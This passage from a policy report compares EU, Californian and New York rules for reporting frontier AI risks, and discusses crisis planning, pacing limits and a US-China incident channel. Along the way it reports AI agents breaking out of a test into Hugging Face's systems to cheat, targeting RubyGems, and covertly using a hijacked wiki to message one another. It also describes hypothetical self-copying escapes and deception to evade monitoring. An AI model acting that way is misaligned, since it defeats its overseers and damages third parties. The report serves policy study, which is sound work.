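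Finally, the Commission informs the board of national representatives and decides what to do. It may demand documents, run its own tests on the model, order the developer to reduce the risk or, in serious cases, have the model restricted or withdrawn. Article 90 allows the Commission to act but does not require it to. If the alert concerned an unclassified model, the Commission can designate it as a systemic risk, which triggers the extra duties.

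This procedure could catch some jumps that a computing threshold would miss, such as when somebody discovers a new ability in an old model. But the scientists have to suspect something first, and they rarely see a model before its release.

The panel also started late. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned in July 2025 to rely on the panel's alerts for a year, until it gained full powers of investigation. But the Commission appointed the panel's members only in June 2026, two months before that year ended, so there was no panel to issue an alert when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April.

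No qualified alert from the AI Act's scientific panel is publicly known. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which covers the panel's work up to 23 November 2026, does not mention one. The panel may still have sent one, since alerts go to the AI Office in confidence. It is known to have helped the AI Office draft questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, and Miles Brundage, who took part in the debate over an AGI race.

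### What Brussels had enforced by late 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The amendment did not delay enforcement against the developers of general-purpose models.

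According to the law-firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and use its formal powers if those fail. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from tests. The enforcement steps the Commission has publicly described are requests of this kind, not fines or withdrawals.

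Those escapes revealed a gap in the law. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken out of a hacking test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in mainly to a research model available only to its own staff. But the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) think this means the Act doesn't cover testing. The AI Office asked its questions anyway, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as the first test of whether the Act applies.

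In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Herbosch, a member of the scientific panel, and Hannes Bastians conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that developers might not have to report future incidents. OpenAI did report the break-in. In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that the company had not reported a case in which its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry.

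In another incident, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Commission spokesman's confirmation that OpenAI had reported the incident, but Euractiv wrote that it had not. No one has shown that anybody lost money or data, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied. Still, a government would want to hear about an early sign like agents coordinating unnoticed for two months.

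### California's law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law aimed at potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Before releasing a model, they must also publish a report on its abilities and the results of their risk assessments. The public therefore sees much of what European and American companies tell the AI Office in private, a difference that Davis Wright Tremaine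 (2025) points out. Companies may remove details to protect trade secrets and security.

According to Brookings, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. The definition of such an incident is narrow. A model that escapes its developer's control counts if it causes death or injury. If nobody is hurt, it counts if the model deceived its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify.

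SB 53 requires more than the European rules do for models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the California Legislature. Their published frameworks must also cover internal use, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. If Anthropic assessed the risk of using Mythos Preview inside the company before April, California should have received a summary, but outsiders can't check whether it mentioned hacking.

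The law also forbids companies to punish safety staff who warn of a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for such warnings. An engineer may know about a jump in a test result months before any official does. The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for warnings.

### New York's version and the attempt to override the states

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after changes that aligned several of its definitions with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It differs from California's law mainly in setting a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and in creating an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to administer the law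 and write further rules.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Who receives reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

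For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum European fine is €300 million. The American fines are tiny for a company that size, so the state laws rely more on publicity and on companies' wish to avoid being sued by the attorney general. New York's legislature originally passed much higher penalties, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, IAPP reports.

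The federal government has tried to stop states from making their own AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump issued an executive order that relies instead on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act days later. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so both laws stand unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. The dispute over who has authority was still unresolved in early 2026, when Morrison Foerster published *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. New York has left room for compromise, since its new office can accept federal rules as an alternative standard for reporting incidents, as Davis Polk explains.

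### One model under both sets of rules

Suppose an American company with several billion dollars in revenue has signed the European Code and sells its models in Europe. On 4 January 2027 it starts training a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. On 1 April its staff begin using the model for their own work, and tests show that it is far better at hacking than anything before it. The company releases it on 1 July.

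| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the AI Office learns | What the American states learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 January | Two weeks of training have passed | The model will exceed 10²⁵ operations | Nothing |
| 1 April | Internal use begins and tests reveal the jump | Nothing new | Nothing yet |
| 30 June | The company's quarterly summary is due in California | Nothing new | California gets a summary of any risk assessment for internal use |
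| 1 July | Public release | The model report, perhaps in an interim version | The published report on the model |
| 22 July | Last day for a delayed report | The full model report | Nothing new |

The AI Office is told about the model first, more than five months before release, but learns only that it is large. California is the first to learn anything about what the model can do, in this example one day before the public. The notice is this short partly because of when the quarterly summary happens to be due. If it had been due on 15 April, the state would have had 11 weeks' notice. If the timing of discoveries is unrelated to the reporting calendar, the average notice for a model used internally for three months is about six weeks.

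The timetable changes if the model escapes on 15 May and gets into another company's network. The developer must notify New York by 18 May, the AI Office by 20 May and California by 30 May if it recognises this the same day and the incident meets each law's definition. If nobody is hurt, the incident may not meet the American definitions, and the developer could argue that the European rules do not yet apply to an unreleased model.

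Officials who received the January notice could ask how testing was going, but they would have to know that this model deserved more attention than the others above the threshold. A worried employee could tell them in April. The company might also give the NSA early access under the voluntary federal framework. That access would reveal much more than any of these reports.

### Computing power as a trigger

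Critics call computing power a poor proxy for danger. A count of training operations would not have revealed the hacking skill of Mythos Preview or the persuasiveness of the updated GPT-4o, and it can miss a small model altogether. The seven-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, one of the models behind the AI-designed viruses, learned from about 2.4 trillion letters of DNA, so by the rule of thumb its training took about 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the European threshold. (It would probably fall outside these rules anyway, because it isn't a general-purpose model.)

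Supporters of thresholds reply that computing power is the only relevant number known before training starts. A threshold based on abilities would be closer to the danger, but somebody would first have to build and test the model. The computing threshold is a defensible way to decide which developers must test their models and keep officials informed, but it is not a measure of risk. Europe partly makes up for this with the qualified alert and the power to designate smaller models. SB 53 has no equivalent for a model below its threshold, even if scientists consider it dangerous.

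### Reports that come late or leave too much out

The Hugging Face break-in shows how late a report can come. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models escaping from their test environment in late May and let the evaluation run. No law clearly required it to tell anyone then. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out about the break-in from a company blog post. A duty to report harm gives little warning of a sudden gain in ability, because the ability already exists by the time it causes harm. A company also can't report what it hasn't noticed, and it was outside researchers who discovered the episodes on RubyGems and the wiki.

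Regulators have a reason to start reporting deadlines only when serious harm occurs, since developers would otherwise send them every odd result from thousands of tests. They can still ask about near misses. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether or not it did damage. These questions are probably the most useful step the office has taken so far to anticipate sudden gains in capability, although they came after the event. A standing duty to report such breaches would be better, if they were defined narrowly enough to keep the number of reports manageable.

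California's summaries come earlier, but they contain the company's own judgment of its model, and SB 53 gives the state no power to test the model. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on incidents, with aggregated and anonymous details. These reports may help researchers see trends, but they will be too general to help a hospital prepare for a particular model.

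### Whether agencies can use what they receive

The AI Office must deal with every leading developer in the world, but its model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Earlier in the year, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. California's Office of Emergency Services works mostly on fires, floods and earthquakes.

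The European system compensates by making developers do most of the testing, often with outside evaluators, so that officials mainly check the work. The office can also call on the scientific panel and on the EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic offered access to Mythos. These arrangements should be enough to find gaps in a model report, but they are a weak basis for challenging a company's claim that its new model is safe, especially in the few days around a release. New York's choice of a financial regulator is promising because its staff are used to examining companies that know far more about their own risks than any outsider, though the regulator will still need people who understand AI.

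### Developers in other countries

The European rules apply to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and the first requests for information went to developers around the world. Companies with European customers have good reason to answer, but a company that gives its model away and earns little in Europe has less reason to. If Moonshot ignored a request about Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Commission could fine it and press European cloud companies not to offer the model, but anyone who had already downloaded the parameters could keep using them.

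Defenders of the rules point out that most frontier developers want European customers, and that a law that covers most of them is better than none. As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required reports of incidents with general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Chinese developers may therefore be used to reporting, but they report to the Chinese government. European and American officials would learn of a sudden gain in a Chinese model's abilities only if China chose to tell them, or if they tested the model after its release.

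## Preparing for surprises that no test foresaw

A report to a regulator helps only if somebody can act on it. The duty to report an escaped model under the European, Californian and New York rules doesn't give officials the means to trace it, contain it and repair the damage. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a government should work out what it would have to do in many different AI crises, and then build first whatever would help in most of them.

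### A forecast that was nearly right

Britain's experience with Covid-19 is their main reason for distrusting plans that start from a prediction. From 2008 to 2020, pandemic influenza topped the government's risk register, which ranks dangers by likelihood and impact. The forecast was close, since Covid-19 was also a pandemic caused by a respiratory virus. But people could spread it without having symptoms, which the preparations for influenza had not allowed for. An official review later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios and paying more attention to how they affect one another. The ability to test huge numbers of people quickly, for example, would have helped against either disease.

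Officials know much less about AI crises than they did about influenza. Experts' forecasts of AI progress differ by orders of magnitude. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out new risks more than two years away, or expected less than once in 100,000 years. Nobody can calculate such a rate for a kind of capability jump that has never happened.

Thresholds avoid part of this problem, because a developer that promises stronger safeguards once a model passes a certain test doesn't have to predict when that will happen. But people still have to agree on where to set the threshold and whether a model has crossed it, and someone has to think of the danger in time to write the test. A developer's threshold also triggers only that developer's own measures. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Anthropic's rules of February 2026 make any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by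 its rivals, so even a clear test result might not slow the company down.

### From scenarios to a list of abilities

Planners begin by writing scenarios that differ as much as possible. Mengesha and colleagues used four kinds of crisis: AI that escapes human control, AI that helps a few people seize power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, they chose three yes-or-no features and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations. For cyberattacks, the features were whether someone intends the harm, whether many people or only a few have the AI, and whether it acts without human approval.

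This is meant to prevent a bias in earlier American planning. Of the 15 scenarios used to draw up a national list of emergency capabilities, 12 concerned terrorism, so a capability useful only against terrorists would have seemed useful in 80 per cent of emergencies.

The planners then list abilities a government might need, each pairing an action with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power". For each scenario, they judge whether each ability is needed, whether officials could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate each ability from one to three on how much it would help and how much harm its use would cause.

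One of the paper's examples is an unreleased frontier model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. A government would have to know who would detect this, which agency would take charge, whom to consult and what law would let it order a shutdown. Suppose the copy starts running on a Monday. On Wednesday the cloud company notices something odd about a customer, and by the next Monday the model has copied itself to a second company abroad. Officials have no reason to order a shutdown before Wednesday, so planners judge how much an order would help that day. They also ask whether a government without the legal power to order a shutdown could create it before the model spread. If an emergency order takes two weeks to draft and approve, it would come too late, so the government needs the power in advance.

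The table adds two more crises, with invented ratings for how much each ability would help (1 is negligible, 3 changes the outcome).

| Response ability | Escaped model on rented computers | Criminals attack hospitals with an open model on their own machines | Engineered virus causes an outbreak | Crises in which it helps | Crises in which it is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lead agency that can mobilise the others | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
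| Joint action with other governments | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Teams that install urgent patches | 2 | 3 | Not needed | 2 | 1 |
| Power to make cloud companies shut down servers | 3 | 1 | Not needed | 1 | 1 |

A government that wants abilities useful in as many crises as possible would start with the first two rows. One that cares only about changing the outcome would choose the last two. If it ruled out measures that could hurt bystanders, it might drop the shutdown power, because a shutdown could cut off innocent customers. Officials can change their priorities without redoing the ratings.

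### What the first trial found

In the pilot, two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under nearly every rule. The exception was when Mengesha and colleagues counted only measures that would change the outcome. Mobilising institutions then qualified in just 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32 per cent. If the general pattern holds, governments could start on coordination before they agree on how likely each crisis is.

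That may be partly due to the wording, because a broadly described ability fits more scenarios than a specific one. "Mobilise institutions" could mean almost anything. Appointing a coordinator would not be enough, because the government would also need people for the coordinator to direct.

Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 abilities and judged that officials could improvise only one of them. In some scenarios where AI escapes control, 12 of the 13 were essential. If each of those 12 worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, all 12 would work at once only 28 per cent of the time. A government that built only half of them might be little safer than one that built none. Cyberattacks and biological attacks were less demanding because existing agencies could improvise more of the response.

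These results come from a small trial. It covered 13 of the 65 abilities on the full list, nobody rated any of them more than twice, and the same team collected the scenarios and judged the abilities. A complete table for 28 scenarios would have 1,820 combinations, each requiring up to five judgments from every expert. Counting every scenario equally still requires prediction, since whoever chooses the scenarios decides what counts most. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their method doesn't tell a government when to spend money on an ability it may never need.

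### Plans and exercises in 2026

Britain already runs a national exercise that could include AI. The Cabinet Office led the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment, which examined all 23 of the government's response capabilities, and for the first time a red team (people who attack a plan to find its weaknesses) tested the work. But the national risk register treats AI as a chronic risk, one that gradually makes other problems worse, rather than as a possible emergency. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment is therefore the only current way to prepare for a sudden AI crisis, and the government has named nobody to work out what such a crisis would require. In June the Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which describes five possible worlds but focuses less on what officials would have to do in them.

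The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included updates to incident response plans. In October 2025, researchers at RAND outlined a plan for responding to a loss of control over AI, but a research organisation's outline gives officials no authority.

At very little cost, a government can name a lead institution for each kind of crisis now and check whether officials know whom to call at AI companies, cloud providers and allied regulators. Chatham House, a British think tank, found that people had built such networks of contacts during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and the Covid-19 pandemic, though it would have been better to have them beforehand.

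The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also makes an economic case for preparing. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. Companies are now adding unpredictable AI agents to such systems, so Jackson thinks countries should expect regular AI accidents. A country that limits the damage could overtake one that gets advanced AI first. For example, if the leader has yearly benefits of 100 from AI and accident losses of 40, it gains 60, while a slower rival with benefits of 80 and losses of 10 gains 70. Governments that fear falling behind often treat precautions as a handicap, and this is a good reason for them to reconsider.

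### Why officials don't use the warnings they get

Before the Tet Offensive of 1968, American analysts saw signs of a Communist build-up in Vietnam but didn't expect a major attack during the Tet holiday. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, legal and cultural barriers kept intelligence agencies and the police from sharing what they knew. Langan Riekhof and Lin use these cases to show that more information often isn't enough. Officials may explain a warning away or fail to pass it on, and those who receive it may be busy with something more urgent, as many were when experts warned of a pandemic before Covid-19.

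One recommended method is horizon scanning, the continuous search of research papers, patents and commercial activity for early signs of change. This would probably have helped with DeepSeek, whose progress was visible to researchers. It would be less useful for a closed model that a company had not announced, like Mythos Preview in March 2026. To learn about such a model early, officials need contacts inside the company.

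Red teams can look for surprises that don't appear in any document. Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest telling scientists and engineers what limits a rival faces and asking what they would do under those limits. A team told to build a leading AI model without the best chips might well have thought of fitting the software closely to the hardware, as DeepSeek's engineers did, because the technique had been known for decades. These exercises fail when the participants know too little about the rival and make the choices they would make themselves.

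Scenario exercises let officials discover before a crisis that two agencies both think they are in charge, or that neither does. AI systems can help by generating many more scenarios than a planning team could. Langan Riekhof and Lin also propose an official devil's advocate to make decision makers consider and prepare for unlikely events. They want reviews after a surprise to examine why policymakers made no plans, as well as why analysts gave no warning. They suggest that politicians can currently blame their own inaction on an intelligence failure.

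Richard Danzig, who was secretary of the US Navy under President Clinton, thinks the American defence department has had enough warnings about AI. "What they need to do is to get out of bed," he says in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview from July 2025. When he pushed in the 1990s to vaccinate some troops against anthrax, some officers wanted to wait for a vaccine against every biological threat. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist, told them this was a fantasy. Danzig sees the same temptation to put off work on today's AI in the belief that a far more powerful system will soon change everything.

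Danzig blames the way large institutions work. Private companies that adapt too slowly lose business to new ones, but the armed forces don't face that competition. The army, navy and air force each defend their own budgets, while hacking has no separate service to argue for it. Experts from the NSA often spend only two or three years at Cyber Command before returning to intelligence work. Danzig wants determined civilian leaders to work with the officers who already understand the technology, promote people who learn it and build closer relations with AI companies. Teddy Collins, who helped write the Biden administration's policy on AI and national security, encountered a different problem. Officials told him they understood AI, then described how it might speed up one process by 30 per cent. Officials who expect changes of that size may act promptly but prepare for far less than what happens.

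Danzig argues for speed because a lead in hacking ability is valuable but doesn't last. Events in 2026 support him. Project Glasswing's members had about seven months before anyone could download a comparable model, and an organisation that waited for proof of the danger would have used up much of that time.

Acting on an uncertain warning makes sense when the action costs much less than the harm it could prevent. If isolating a water company's control systems costs £1 million and would prevent £50 million of damage in an attack, it is worth doing when the chance of an attack is above 2 per cent. Officials would then expect most such precautions to prove unnecessary, and would need political protection when that happened. Applying the same reasoning to sabotage or a military strike is dangerous, because a rival can retaliate and nobody can undo the attack.

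### Making each step smaller

Developers could try to avoid making a large jump instead of preparing for one. By late 2026 people in Washington and the AI industry were calling this "pacing", which means choosing how fast AI development goes and slowing down when institutions can't keep up. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing from a pause and complains that nobody has settled what it would involve in practice.

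On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits would rise over time, but developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the proposal, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The criticism is fair if developers can judge their own safeguards, but a limit enforced by an outsider could still give defenders some extra time.

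A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a yardstick based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose a model gives the correct next three words of a text probabilities of 50, 25 and 12.5 per cent. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. A better model that gave each correct word a probability of 50 per cent would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, here 1.39 and 0.69. They call this logarithm pretraining loss when they measure it before a model's later training.

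*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on this logarithmic scale, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a much more recent model about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki links scores below 0.8 to major new abilities in hacking and mathematics, though the drop in scores looks small.

Progress on this measure has sped up sharply. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If developers had agreed to stop for a safety review after every fall of 0.05, they would have stopped every 27 months at the old rate and would stop about every four months at the new one. Unlike a yearly schedule, a limit of this kind requires more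 frequent reviews when progress speeds up.

The acceleration may be less dramatic than it looks. OpenAI tested the models on a small set of its own code. Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model of AI agents, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks this is unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

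### What a limit on perplexity would miss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

First, it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and reward to solve problems, write code and assist people. The table shows OpenAI models with their approximate loss and score on a general index of capability, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

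| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit based on loss would have treated GPT-4o and o3 as nearly the same model, and stopped GPT-4.5 before either of them. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A perplexity limit would have detected almost none of the enormous improvement in models over that period.

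The measure is also easy to game. According to oaoage, Kaplan warns that developers can shift the number by changing how they organise training or format the test. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses fall but not the losses themselves. Regulators could reduce the problem by giving every company's models the same secret test, though differences in how models divide text into tokens would still complicate the comparison.

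Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also points out that a company could use the wait to find better ways to train models. Its next step might then be bigger than it would have been without the wait, which is the opposite of what pacing is meant to achieve.

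Anthropic would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A combination would be harder to game and would cover more of what matters, but companies would have more to argue about when the measures gave conflicting results. A limit based on perplexity still has an advantage over one based on computing power, because perplexity reflects improvements in training methods as well as bigger training runs.

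No general measure can show which dangerous ability will come next. Mowshowitz quotes the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Smaller steps would give testers more chances to find an unexpected ability, but testers would still have to look for it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses his proposals, which include a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and outside evaluators who would work inside companies with the same kind of access as employees. These evaluators could learn of a jump in capability on the day a test revealed it, months before some of the reports that existing laws require. But neither an American law nor an agreement between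 American companies would slow a Chinese developer.

### A line between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two months later. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. The meeting therefore produced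 a shared principle but no published rule that either side could accuse the other of breaking.

An incident channel can be useful even without such rules. Danzig describes a cyberattack by a rival's AI system in which the victim can't tell whether it was deliberate, a malfunction or the equivalent of a leak from a biological laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. They could as easily have got into a Chinese company's, and Chinese officials would then have found an American AI inside their networks with no explanation.

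If an escaped AI model attacked a rival country's computers, a call saying it was an accident would prove little, because a deliberate attacker would say the same. The caller would have to add something the other side could use and check, such as the addresses the model was attacking from, the time it escaped and a way to block it. If the attack then stopped, the explanation would be more believable. But sharing those details might expose weaknesses or secret methods, so officials would hesitate to send them to a rival.

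A sudden gain is harder to discuss. A government could tell its rival that it had a new hacking model and was using it to repair its own systems, which might correct an exaggerated rumour. But the rival couldn't check whether the model was also searching the rival's own networks, and if it expected the gain to leave it permanently weaker, an honest account could make it more inclined to act early. The channel could at least give the two sides time to negotiate, if neither believed it had only days left to act.

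A hotline call can also go unanswered. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Using the hotline regularly for minor incidents would help, because officials would get to know one another and a call would be less alarming. Joint exercises could use scenarios like those of Mengesha and colleagues, which come from published sources and reveal no intelligence.

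Even if both governments answer promptly, they may not know what has happened. An American official who received a worried call from Beijing would first have to call the developer, which may not know either. For example, outside researchers were the first to notice some of what OpenAI's agents had done.
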